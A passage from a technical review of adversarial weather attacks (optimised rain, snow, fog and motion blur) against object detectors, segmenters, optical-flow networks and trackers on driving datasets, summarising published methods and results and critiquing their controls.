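7. After the last target type, compare L_sum with L_min. If it is lower, store it as the new L_min and keep the current rainy image as the best so far.
8. Repeat from step 2 until S rounds are complete, then return the best image.

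The attack lowers the loss here, whereas it raised the loss for the classifier, because L_j now measures how far the model's output is from the wrong output that the attack aims for.

In the experiments, S was 20 and the losses came from RAP, so the rain attacked the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues optimised their own noise for the maximum of 210 steps in every experiment, so rain might do more damage with a longer search. RAP also stops once the image differs too much from the original, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Rain that brightens 5% of the pixels by 0.3 produces a change of 0.0045, so visible rain could hardly stay within this limit. Zhai and colleagues do not say whether they dropped it.

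The printed algorithm looks wrong, or at least questionable, because it sets L_sum to zero only once, before the loop, and then keeps adding to it. If the loss is positive, the total can only grow, so the algorithm would always select the first image, whose rain is still random. That would make the reported damage hard to explain, so the code presumably resets the total in each round.

The other detail is that step 5 takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel before passing it back to the weather parameters. In a norm-bounded attack, each pixel changes independently, so a small enough step along the signs always improves the objective. This doesn't hold for rain, because the pixels of a streak change together and their signs can give the wrong direction for the streak as a whole. Suppose a streak covers four pixels, and brightening it slightly would lower the loss by 10 units through the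 first pixel and raise it by 1 unit through each of the other three. Brightening the streak would lower the loss by 7 units overall, but the algorithm dims it because three of the four signs point that way. Passing back the full gradient and taking the sign only at the weather parameters would give the right direction for each parameter.

### Segmenters and the pixels already lost

Zhai and colleagues left segmentation for future work. The standard loss of a segmenter is the average over all P pixels of an image,

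L = (1/P) · Σ_i L_i, with L_i = −log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the segmenter gives to the correct class at pixel i. An attack that simply raises this average wastes much of its effort. The gradient of L_i with respect to the raw score of the correct class has size 1 − p_i. A pixel that the segmenter labels correctly with a probability of 0.95 therefore contributes 0.05, and a pixel that it already gets wrong, with only 0.05 left for the correct class, contributes 0.95. The lost pixel counts 19 times as much, although pushing it further changes no label.

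Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into correctly and wrongly labelled pixels and weight the two parts differently:

L = (1/P) · [ (1 − λ) · Σ_correct L_i + λ · Σ_wrong L_i ], with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ is 0 at the start, so only correctly labelled pixels count. At step 11 it is 0.25, which gives them three times the weight of the others, and by step 20 the two weights are almost equal. Keeping λ at 0 throughout, which is in effect what DAG does, did not work well for Gu and colleagues. Once the attack ignored the lost pixels, some of them became correct again.

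Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split. A pixel's weight jumps when its label flips, which can make the attack's direction swing back and forth from step to step. CosPGD instead multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label,

weight_i = p_i / √(Σ_c p_i,c²)

where p_i,c is the probability of class c at pixel i. With two classes, a pixel that is barely right at 0.51 gets a weight of 0.72, one that is barely wrong at 0.49 gets 0.69, and one that is clearly lost at 0.05 gets 0.05. The weight fades smoothly, and the method needs no schedule for λ.

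On the PASCAL VOC photographs, with noise of at most about 8/255 per pixel, 100 steps of the plain attack (PGD) reduced the mIoU of the segmenter DeepLabV3 to 6.79%. SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. In example images from Agnihotri and colleagues, PGD and SegPGD made the segmenter label most of the picture as one class that was present in it, and the region that truly belonged to this class stayed correctly labelled. CosPGD changed the labels in that region too.

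### Replacing the pixel step with a weather step

Both teams built these weights for norm-bounded noise, but the weights depend only on the segmenter's output, so a weather attack could use them unchanged. What has to change is the update. A noise attack moves each pixel a small step and then clips it to within ε of its original value. A weather attack applies the chain rule to get the gradient for each weather parameter w,

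∂L/∂w = Σ_i (∂L/∂x′_i) · (∂x′_i/∂w)

where x′_i is pixel i of the weathered image and the second factor comes from the renderer. It then moves w and clips it to its plausible range.

A single step size no longer suits every parameter. A 0.01 change in fog brightness is barely visible, but raising the scattering coefficient β by 0.01 per metre halves the light that arrives from an object 70 metres away. Some limits are also hard to enforce by clipping. The rain attack limits the number of dots, which has no useful gradient, so Zhai and colleagues fix that number when they scatter the dots.

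The rule for choosing the best image would also need to change. Algorithm 2 keeps the image with the best loss, but for a segmenter a higher loss may come only from pixels that were already mislabelled. Gu and colleagues measure progress by the share of mislabelled pixels, which would be a better criterion here too. Twenty steps may also be too few. Gu and colleagues found that a 100-step noise attack could bring an adversarially trained segmenter's mIoU close to zero on Cityscapes, although such networks had looked more robust in earlier tests with weaker attacks.

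Misclassified pixels would probably return to the correct class more often under a weather attack than under a noise attack. Noise can be changed in one region without affecting pixels that are already misclassified elsewhere, but changing the rain's direction moves every streak in the image. This is another reason to keep some weight on misclassified pixels in the loss.

### How many numbers the attack can change

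At its density limit of 0.005, the rain attack can place about 2,329 dots on a KITTI image of 1,242 by 375 pixels. Each dot has a brightness and a kernel with N + 1 weights for each of three colour channels, where N is the number of steps in the simulated exposure. If N were 10, each dot would have 34 numbers, for a total of about 79,000, plus the shared shift. The table compares this with other attacks on the same image.

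| Attack | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Uniform fog | 2 |
| Snow with 3,000 flakes | 24,000 |
| Rain with 2,329 dots and N = 10 | about 79,000 |
| Fog with separate values for every pixel, before smoothing | 931,500 |
| Norm-bounded noise | 1,397,250 |

With this many dots, an attack can treat objects separately. At this density, a car that fills 100 by 60 pixels has about 30 dots over it, and a distant pedestrian of 15 by 40 pixels has three. Streaks that start outside an object's box can also cross it. The optimiser can brighten the dots over the car to hide it without changing those over the pedestrian. Only the direction and length of the streaks are the same for all objects.

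Uniform fog has one density and one colour for the whole scene, so a single setting has to work against every object. How much the fog dims an object depends mainly on its distance. At a density of β = 0.03 per metre, 17% of the light from a pedestrian at 60 metres reaches the camera, compared with 74% of the light from a car at 10 metres. Dimming the car as much as the pedestrian would take a β of 0.18, six times as high. If thicker fog makes every object harder to recognise, the optimiser will push β to its upper limit, a setting that could be found without a gradient.

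The fog colour that best hides a light object can leave a dark one visible. Against a distant background that has faded completely into the fog, the scattering model gives an object a contrast of t·|J − A|. Suppose a white van (J = 0.9) and a pedestrian in a dark coat (J = 0.2) are both 20 metres away in fog with t = 0.67. Fog with A = 0.9 hides the van completely but leaves the pedestrian with a contrast of 0.47. Darker fog with A = 0.6 lowers the pedestrian's contrast to 0.27 but raises the van's to 0.20. The gradients from the two objects push A in opposite directions and can cancel, even though the attack could hide either object alone.

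Noise attacks give some idea of how much weaker an attack becomes when the same perturbation is used on every image. Chow and colleagues also computed a single noise pattern meant to make objects vanish from any image. It left the YOLOv3 detector with an mAP of 14.2%, compared with 0.3% for noise fitted to each image. For an SSD detector, the figures were 46.2% and 9.9%. Real fog is similarly restricted because it cannot be adjusted for each frame.

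### Searching without gradients

Gradients are unavailable when the detector is a closed product or when the weather comes from a conventional simulator. If there are only a few weather settings, an attacker can test them all. *ALLUDE* (2026), a simulator framework for testing attacks on detectors, has nine weather presets: clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog. Testing every preset takes only nine runs per scene, but it misses any failure that occurs between them. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes a discrete search for car camouflage that needs neither the detector's weights nor a differentiable renderer. The same kind of search could choose weather settings.

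CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a common choice for continuous parameters. It draws a batch of parameter sets from a bell-shaped distribution, renders and scores each one, and ranks them. It then shifts the distribution towards the best sets, stretches it along the directions that helped, and draws the next batch. *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it against vision-language models, which match images with text. The attack adjusts six rain parameters (brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur) and the position, strength and reach of several light sources. It improved as the batch grew from 5 to 15 sets and gained little beyond that. Twenty rounds of 15 would take 300 queries for each image.

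CMA-ES suits a renderer like this one far better than it suits the streak-by-streak rain attack. That attack has 79,000 parameters, so the full matrix describing the shape of the distribution would have more than six billion entries.

Hu and colleagues consider the physical settings difficult to optimise directly, even with few parameters. They argue that images and language are so tightly coupled in these models that changing the rain often alters the picture's appearance without changing the model's interpretation of it. They also describe the parameter space as non-convex, with unstable gradients. They therefore start with an easier problem. Stage 1 blends a fixed layer of rain into the image and adjusts only the strength of the blend, to narrow the gap between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. Stage 2 keeps that strength and uses CMA-ES to search over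 the raindrops and lights.

The evidence that the first stage is necessary is fairly weak. On one model, Stage 1 alone succeeded on at most 12.7% of images, while the complete attack could still reach 26% to 57.7% when Stage 1 had done poorly. The component tests removed the multi-scale raindrops or the lighting, but not Stage 1. All these figures come from classifying 300 everyday photographs. The argument about language does not apply to an ordinary detector, but an uneven parameter space where the search often gets stuck might well be a problem there too.

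Closed detectors make the search harder because they usually return only boxes above a confidence threshold. If the confidence of a pedestrian's box falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the search is making progress. Once the box disappears, the score stops changing and no longer shows whether the confidence is just below the threshold or far below it. If the product returns boxes without confidences, the search gets no signal until a box moves or disappears. Where confidences are returned, summing them over all boxes that match real objects at least gives the search a score to reduce while those boxes remain.

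*Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses gradients to optimise patterns of painted rectangles on the road, with 4 to 35 parameters. To make this possible, it pastes the patterns into camera images with a simple differentiable method. It then tests them in 40 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. A weather version could optimise β in the scattering formula, set the simulator's fog to match, and check whether the detector still fails.

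## What the attacks did on driving datasets

Nearly all the published scores for optimised weather on driving images come from two papers. Zhai and colleagues attacked detectors on KITTI with rain. Gao and colleagues used their patch-quilting generator on Cityscapes to attack detectors and instance segmenters with rain, snow, raindrops and lens dirt. In these experiments the targeted network lost 86% to 94% of its mAP.

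### Rain on KITTI and COCO

Zhai and colleagues optimised their rain against one detector, a Faster R-CNN that uses VGG16 to extract image features. They then tested the same rainy images on four other versions of Faster R-CNN, which replace VGG16 with MobileNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 or ResNet-152. For comparison, they ran two noise attacks, RAP and UEA. RAP targets region proposals, and the rain attack also uses its loss. UEA produces its noise with a generator network. The table gives mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

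| Core of Faster R-CNN | KITTI, clear | KITTI, RAP | KITTI, UEA | KITTI, optimised rain | COCO, clear | COCO, optimised rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (target) | 74.6 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet | 72.3 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 15.4 | 52.4 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.1 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 18.2 | 56.8 | 19.7 |

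On KITTI, the rain damaged every version more than either kind of noise did. It beat RAP by 3 points on the target and by 5 to 6 points on the others. The comparison favours the rain, though, because RAP has to keep its changes small, while the rain is allowed to brighten thousands of pixels strongly. Random rain of the same density would be a better baseline, but Zhai and colleagues tested that only on classifiers.

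On COCO, RAP reduced the VGG16 version's mAP to 3.3 and UEA reduced it to 5.7, so the white-box results are similar to those on KITTI. Transfer was weaker on COCO, where the ResNet-101 version kept half of its score with rain, compared with only 23% on KITTI. RAP's noise shows a similar gap (54% and 30%), so the cause is probably the datasets or the detectors trained on them, not the rain. KITTI's street scenes resemble each other far more than COCO's photographs do, which might give separately trained detectors similar weaknesses.

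The KITTI test used 7,480 images, almost exactly the size of the labelled training set. These were presumably training images, because KITTI keeps the labels of its official test images private. Zhai and colleagues do not say which of them the detectors had been trained on. If it was many of them, the clear-weather scores are too high and the drops look larger than they would on new streets. The paper also gives no AP for separate classes, and a detector with an mAP of 5.6 might still find some nearby cars while missing every pedestrian.

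### The watering can

In Zhai and colleagues' test with a watering can, a Faster R-CNN detector failed on both the computed image and the sprayed scene. This shows that sprayed water can defeat a detector, but it is little evidence that the optimisation helped. The attack sets the brightness of thousands of streaks individually, while the sprayed water reproduced only their overall density and slant. Zhai and colleagues concede that the computed and sprayed rain do not look very similar, and they suggest better rain-making equipment. A control with the same amount of water falling at other slants, which they do not report, would be more useful. If the detector failed then too, the computed slant would be irrelevant.

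The stated aim is only to show that the computed parameters can guide a simulation of rain that makes a network fail. Even for that purpose, a watering can is limited because it puts drops in a small volume of air, while rain fills the whole depth of a street.

### Rain, snow, drops and dirt on Cityscapes

Gao and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN on the whole Cityscapes validation set. Mask R-CNN is an instance segmenter that adds a branch for outlining each object to Faster R-CNN. The attack raised the target model's own training loss over 300 steps. It used the latent codes from the last step, even if an earlier step had done more damage.

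Each patch of the weather pattern has a code of 128 numbers. Rain streaks and snow use patches of 64 by 64 pixels, so the attack can adjust about 66,000 numbers on a full-size Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Raindrops and lens dirt use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which raises the total to about 262,000. The strength factor γ is 0.3 for snow and raindrops, and −0.3 for lens dirt so that it darkens the image as real dirt would.

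The table shows mAP in per cent for the two targets and for four networks of other designs. Gao and colleagues do not state their IoU rule, so the figures are not comparable with those from KITTI.

| Weather optimised on | Tested on | Clear | Rain streaks | Raindrops | Snow | Lens dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 32.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
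| Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | 46.6 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 12.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | 36.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | PointRend | 37.1 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | SOLO | 34.9 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 9.4 |

The Faster R-CNN scores for raindrops and snow are swapped in another table of the same paper. They differ by less than one point, so the swap has no meaningful effect.

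The four weather effects did similar damage to the networks they targeted. On Faster R-CNN, the strongest rival was AdvPatch, which optimises a small conspicuous patch instead of the whole image and cut the mAP to 5.5. Rain streaks, snow and lens dirt lowered it slightly more, and raindrops slightly less. On Mask R-CNN, all four effects lowered the mAP clearly more than the only rival tested, a noise attack called UAP, which cut it to 6.3. The weather effects' lead over AdvPatch was larger on detectors that neither had been optimised for. AdvPatch left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 12.5 and Deformable DETR with 15.4, and every weather effect left both detectors with less.

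Weather optimised on the detector, Faster R-CNN, also worked on the instance segmenter, Mask R-CNN. Rain streaks cut Mask R-CNN's score from 36.4 to 5.1, raindrops to 5.5 and lens dirt to 7.7. Weather optimised on Mask R-CNN cut Faster R-CNN's score from 40.3 to between 8.2 (snow) and 10.1 (lens dirt). Gao and colleagues present this as transfer between tasks, but it is an easy test of transfer because the two networks share most of their design.

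Rain streaks optimised on Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 with 24% of its clear-weather score and Deformable DETR with 20%. These results are more informative than results on detectors similar to Faster R-CNN, because YOLOv3 has no proposal stage and Deformable DETR is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another directly.

However, transfer may explain less of these low scores than it seems to. Gao and colleagues report no scores for unoptimised patterns, and a layer of bright snow over the whole street might harm YOLOv3 whichever network the attacker targeted. Their ImageNet results add to this doubt. Patterns optimised on one classifier, ResNet-18, cut its accuracy from 67.3% to between 2.1% and 4.3%, but the same images cut VGG-19's accuracy only from 68.3% to about 50%. It would be surprising if the effect of optimisation transferred so much better between detectors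 of very different designs. Street scenes contain many small objects, and the weather alone may hide a good share of them.

Defences designed for pixel noise hardly helped against these attacks. Gao and colleagues passed the attacked images through JPEG compression, a filter that suppresses fine detail, a denoising network, and two generative networks trained to restore clean images. Even with the best defence for each pattern, Faster R-CNN's mAP stayed below 10, a recovery fraction of at most 0.13. Smoothing removes faint noise but leaves visible snowflakes mostly intact. On ImageNet, the first three defences almost completely undid one standard noise attack, raising ResNet-18's accuracy from 0% to between 64.0% and 65.5%.

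It is harder to judge how natural the attacked street scenes look, because Gao and colleagues applied three automatic image-quality scores to ImageNet photographs, not to Cityscapes. The paper shows example street images but includes no viewer ratings.

### Semantic segmentation and the newest detectors

A brief literature search found no attack that optimises weather against a semantic segmenter on Cityscapes, BDD100K or ACDC, and none from 2024 to 2026 that optimises haze or snow against YOLO or transformer detectors on driving data. A search this brief could easily have missed a paper, so such attacks may exist.

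Cityscapes segmenters have been targets of noise attacks for almost a decade. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) attacked FCN-8s, a segmenter with an mIoU of 64.8%, with noise patterns designed to work on any image. One pattern was designed to make the segmenter output the same street scene for every image, and another to erase all pedestrians while leaving the other labels unchanged. A weather attack that adjusts each streak or flake separately could also try to erase pedestrians, but the streaks that hide a pedestrian would also cross the road and buildings nearby.

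Recent weather tests for segmenters use weather that is not optimized against the model. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) applied 32 image perturbations to semantic segmentation and to lane-keeping and cruise-control systems, but left gradient-based perturbations for future work. *WeatherReasonSeg* renders fog at the same three β values (0.32, 1.2 and 2.0) for every model.

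Recent attacks that optimise weather mostly target other models, such as aerial image classifiers and vision-language models. Zarei and colleagues come closer to driving, but their diffusion model does not keep the original street, so their results include no score for a KITTI or Cityscapes scene.

### Optical flow, the nearest dense task

Optical flow networks, like semantic segmentation networks, produce an output for every pixel, but they predict motion instead of a class. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised snow, rain and fog to make six flow networks predict no motion anywhere in the scene. They measured the damage as the average distance, in pixels, between the motion predicted with and without the weather. They ran all the attacks on Sintel, an animated film, and tested only random weather on KITTI.

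The table compares the weather attacks with two norm-bounded noise attacks, PCFA and I-FGSM. Higher numbers mean more damage. The noise and snow figures cover the full Sintel training set, while the rain and fog figures cover a subset of 115 frame pairs.

| Flow network | PCFA noise | I-FGSM noise | Optimised snow | Optimised rain | Optimised fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.77 | 7.58 | 16.83 | 21.95 | 2.32 |
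| FlowNetCRobust | 13.82 | 13.69 | 16.28 | 19.85 | 3.37 |
| SpyNet | 7.83 | 5.07 | 9.94 | 8.37 | 2.28 |
| RAFT | 12.96 | 11.07 | 10.32 | 9.53 | 0.92 |
| GMA | 12.83 | 11.40 | 9.85 | 8.22 | 0.97 |
| FlowFormer | 14.68 | 12.35 | 7.10 | 5.82 | 0.73 |

FlowNet2 and FlowFormer fit Schmalfuss and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to pixel noise goes with vulnerability to weather. FlowNet2 was second only to SpyNet in withstanding noise but was damaged most by snow, while FlowFormer was damaged most by PCFA noise and least by snow. SpyNet fits less well. It withstood noise best and was damaged more by snow than by noise, but snow damaged RAFT and GMA about as much. With six networks, the safest conclusion is that a network's good result against noise is weak evidence of how it will handle weather.

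Their explanation is that accurate networks such as FlowFormer detect individual flakes as small moving objects. Coarser networks spread each flake's motion over the surrounding area. It is unknown whether detectors and segmenters show the same pattern, since neither estimates motion.

The attack may not have found the most damaging snow. In a separate test with grey particles, optimising only colour and transparency changed SpyNet's output by 8.94 pixels, while also optimising the flakes' positions changed it by only 7.78. The joint search should have done at least as well because it had more freedom, but its step size was a hundred times smaller, which was probably too small for colour and transparency. The attacks in the table used the same small step.

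Random fog changed the six networks' output by 3.24 to 5.87 pixels on the full training set, more than the optimised fog did on the subset. The choice of frames does not seem to explain this, because optimised snow did slightly more damage on the subset than on the full set. Part of the reason may be that the attack rewards predictions of zero motion, so the optimiser may have removed large false movements that random fog caused. These figures are poor evidence that optimising fog makes it more harmful.

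*Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, tested transfer against random snow, a control that Gao and colleagues lack. It measured how far a prediction remained from zero motion, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For FlowNet2, random snow gave 21.93, snow optimised on FlowNet2 itself gave 3.19, and snow optimised on GMA gave 14.21. Relative to random snow, the transferred snow lowered the number by about 40% as much as the direct attack did, the best transfer result for any pair of networks. On SpyNet, snow optimised on the other two networks did no better than random snow.

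### Motion blur against trackers

In *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2021) attacked trackers. These are networks that receive a box around an object in the first frame of a video and then follow that object. The study used general tracking videos, not driving data.

Their attack estimates the real movement between two successive video frames (the optical flow), uses it to construct 17 images that represent successive moments of the exposure, and averages these into one blurred frame. Objects that move at different speeds therefore blur by different amounts, which the two-region blur attack on classifiers cannot reproduce. The optimiser can change how the movement at each pixel is spread over the exposure and how much weight each of the 17 images has in that pixel's average.

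On the OTB100 videos, the attack cut the SiamRPN++ tracker's precision, a measure of how closely the predicted centre of the object matches the true one, from 87.8% to 46.1%. Ordinary blur, with steady movement and equal weights, cut it only to 86.2%. Much of the difference comes from weights that no ordinary camera would produce. When Guo and colleagues kept the weights equal and optimised just the movement, precision fell to 67.6%. They also trained a network to predict the blur in one pass, which takes about 43 milliseconds per frame instead of 662. This version cut precision to 55.3%, but only to 80.8% with equal weights.

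Transfer was limited. Blur computed for SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 core lowered the precision of four other trackers by between 0.2 and 12.3 points.

The slower version blurred only every fifth frame, but the tracker still lost almost half its precision. Four clear frames between attacks were evidently not enough for it to recover reliably. This kind of tracker searches near the object's last known position, so one mistake can lead to the next. A car that runs its detector on the whole image in every frame might recover sooner, but these experiments did not test that.

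### Which combinations have results

The grid below counts only weather optimised against a network. It excludes *fakeWeather* (2022), whose rain, snow and hail masks fooled classifiers of small images in 30% to 82.5% of cases, because the masks are generated using only the image size and so count here as random weather. The grid includes a fog attack on automated steering that Schmalfuss and colleagues list in their review.

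A result may exist even where a cell is marked "none found". The blur cells are marked "not checked" because blur attacks on driving cameras may well exist. For example, *AD²* (2026) adds Poltergeist, an attack usually associated with motion blur, to the camera images of a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. It uses these images to train and test a model that recognises attacks.

| Weather | Detection | Instance segmentation | Semantic segmentation | Related task | Classification |
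|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | Driving data: KITTI and Cityscapes | Driving data: Cityscapes | None found | Optical flow on a film | Yes |
| Raindrops and lens dirt | Driving data: Cityscapes | Driving data: Cityscapes | None found | None found | Yes |
| Snow | Driving data: Cityscapes | Driving data: Cityscapes | None found | Optical flow on a film | Yes |
| Fog | None found | None found | None found | Optical flow on a film; automated steering | Yes |
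| Motion blur | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Tracking in general videos | Yes |

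## How much optimisation adds to ordinary bad weather

Even unoptimised heavy rain lowers a detector's score. To measure what optimisation adds, researchers have to test the same network on the same images in clear conditions, in random weather, and in optimised weather of equal strength. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 75 in clear weather, 50 in random rain and 10 in optimised rain. Random rain lowers the score by 25 points, and optimisation lowers it by another 40. Without the random-rain score, the whole 65-point drop would seem to come from optimisation.

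### Matched rain on classifiers

Zhai and colleagues ran this control only on image classifiers. They took random rain from an existing streak database and matched it to their optimised rain by the area the streaks cover. They tested two amounts of rain, optimised with dots on 0.1% and 0.5% of the pixels. The attack targeted Inception v3, and three other classifiers received the same images. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 photographs that each network misclassified. The clear-weather column is 100 minus the accuracy Zhai and colleagues report in a separate test.

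| Classifier | Clear | Light rain, random | Light rain, optimised | Heavy rain, random | Heavy rain, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (target) | 4.1 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 45.5 | 98.6 |
| Inception v4 | 2.9 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 54.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.2 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Xception | 4.0 | 38.8 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 62.5 |

On Inception v3, heavy random rain added 41 percentage points to the error rate and optimisation added another 53. The amount of rain mattered much less than its arrangement, since going from light to heavy random rain added only 6 points.

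On the other three classifiers, heavy random rain did about the same damage as on Inception v3, but optimisation added only 8.5 to 18.5 percentage points to the error rate. For Inception v4, the error rate was 43.2% with random rain and 54.3% with optimised rain, so random rain alone accounted for almost four fifths of the added errors. The optimiser seems to have found mostly weaknesses specific to Inception v3, rather than rain that is hard for classifiers in general. An outsider without a copy of the target network would therefore gain little over random rain. A manufacturer can use the attack on its own network, but should repeat the search whenever the network changes, because the old failures may not carry over.

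The two kinds of rain are not perfectly matched. Streak area counts the pixels a streak touches, however bright they are, so the attack can brighten its streaks without increasing their area. The random streaks also come from a different renderer. Some of the 53 points may therefore reflect brightness or drawing style. A cleaner control would put the optimised rain layer on a different photograph, keeping its density, slant and brightness but removing only its fit to the image. Xie and colleagues ran this kind of control by shuffling their noise, which then hardly harmed their detector.

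The KITTI experiment has no such control, so we don't know how much of the detectors' loss is due to optimisation. If detectors behave like the classifiers, ordinary rain could explain much of the loss on the four versions of Faster R-CNN that the attack did not target. However, these versions share most of their design with the target, so the effect of optimisation may transfer better to them. Zhai and colleagues could have added a rough control with almost no extra work by scoring the detectors on the attack's first image, whose rain is still random.

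### What random weather costs

Tests of random weather on driving images give a rough idea of the missing baseline. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) tested six detectors on KITTI and six segmenters on Cityscapes. They tested each network in 15 conditions: clear weather, seven rain rates from 1 to 200 millimetres per hour, and seven fog levels with visibility from 750 down to 30 metres.

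Their renderer simulates the fall of every drop of at least 1 millimetre and draws a streak for each drop that is large enough to see. Drops too far away to fill a pixel instead dim the scene like fog. The share of light that reaches the camera from distance d is

exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and d is presumably in kilometres, since metres would make even light rain opaque. At 200 millimetres per hour, 34% of the light from a car 100 metres away gets through. Halder and colleagues calculated that only 1.24% of the drops in a 50-millimetre rain cover a pixel or more. Most of their rain is thus the distant veil that Zhai and colleagues' generator leaves out.

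At the highest rain rate, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather mAP, and R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN lost 25 to 30%. Faster R-CNN was one of the two most robust. Most detectors still found large objects that faced the camera. The segmenters did far worse, each losing at least 30% of its score in heavy fog and almost 60% or more in the heaviest rain. ESPNet, one of the three best segmenters in clear weather, lost 85% in that rain and came last.

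Halder and colleagues suggest that rain hurt segmentation more than fog did because the streaks create conspicuous patterns. This seems plausible, as a segmenter has to label every pixel that a streak crosses, while a detector can recognise a car from the parts between the streaks. The comparison between the two tasks is less certain, because the simulated camera had an exposure of 5 milliseconds for segmentation on Cityscapes and 2 milliseconds for detection on KITTI. At equal speed, a drop therefore left a streak two and a half times as long in the segmentation test.

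For segmenters, these losses limit what an optimiser could add, because if random rain already removes 60% of the score, at most 40% is left. Detectors keep more of their score in random rain, so an optimiser could remove more. Zhai and colleagues' optimised rain removed 92% of Faster R-CNN's mAP on KITTI, far more than any detector lost in the simulated storm. That gap suggests that optimisation has a large effect, but the two tests also differ in renderer and scoring. Halder and colleagues averaged mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, while Zhai and colleagues used only 0.7, a stricter test.

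The simulated storm may also be milder than real rain. Halder and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, before any training on rain, on 1,000 clear and 1,000 rainy images from nuScenes, another driving dataset. Its mAP was 19.5 in clear weather and 10.1 in rain, a loss of 48%. The segmenter PSPNet fell from 40.8 to 18.7, though on only 25 images of each kind. Part of the drop may arise because the rainy images show different streets from the clear ones. Wet roads and splashes, which the renderer leaves out, may also contribute. If so, a comparison with synthetic random rain overstates the harm that optimisation adds.

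More recent detectors also lose much of their score in real bad weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The table gives each detector's clear-weather mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and the percentage of it lost on ACDC.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
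|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 |

Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share in rain, but YOLO11m still had the higher mAP there, 51.7 against 45.2.

The near-zero losses in fog make the detectors look more robust than they are. Mahin and colleagues average over four classes, and their fog images contain only 23 buses. YOLO11m's AP for buses rose from 62 to 69 in fog, which cancelled out a loss of about a tenth of its AP for people. The formula also records any gain as a loss of zero. The clear images come from American roads and the others from Switzerland, so the losses combine the effect of weather with that of a change of country and camera. Scoring ACDC's clear counterpart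 images as well would help separate these effects.

Darkness degraded every detector more than rain or snow did, but neither of the two attacks with scores on driving datasets changes the scene's lighting.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), the broadest recent benchmark, tests 76 segmenters and 61 detectors. Its main results use everyday indoor and outdoor scenes from the ADE20K and COCO datasets. For each network, it reports the lowest score over a list of fixed corruptions, including snow, frost, fog and motion blur, and the score under norm-bounded attacks of 20 steps. Noise of at most 8/255 per pixel made almost all the segmenters fail completely. Among detectors, resistance to noise attacks showed no correlation with resistance to the corruptions. A detector's result in random weather therefore seems a poor guide to how it will do under a noise attack. The benchmark does not test whether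 that result predicts how the detector will do under a weather attack.

Even strong detectors failed almost completely under a few corruptions that use scene depth, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. At that severity, optimised blur could hardly reduce detection performance more than random blur. To measure what optimisation adds, a comparison needs weather mild enough that the detector still works under typical random settings.

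### Many random draws

A single random draw is also a weak opponent for an attack that tries many versions of the weather. Anyone can draw random weather repeatedly and keep the worst result, which needs no gradients. If each draw makes the detector fail with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.05, the chance of at least one failure is 99.4% in 100 draws and just over 50% in 14.

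The calculation assumes that every image has the same p. If 5% of the images fail in any rain and the rest never do, the average failure rate is still 5%, but a hundred draws per image reveal no more failing images than one draw. Researchers would need several draws per image to tell the two cases apart, because the dataset average is the same in both.

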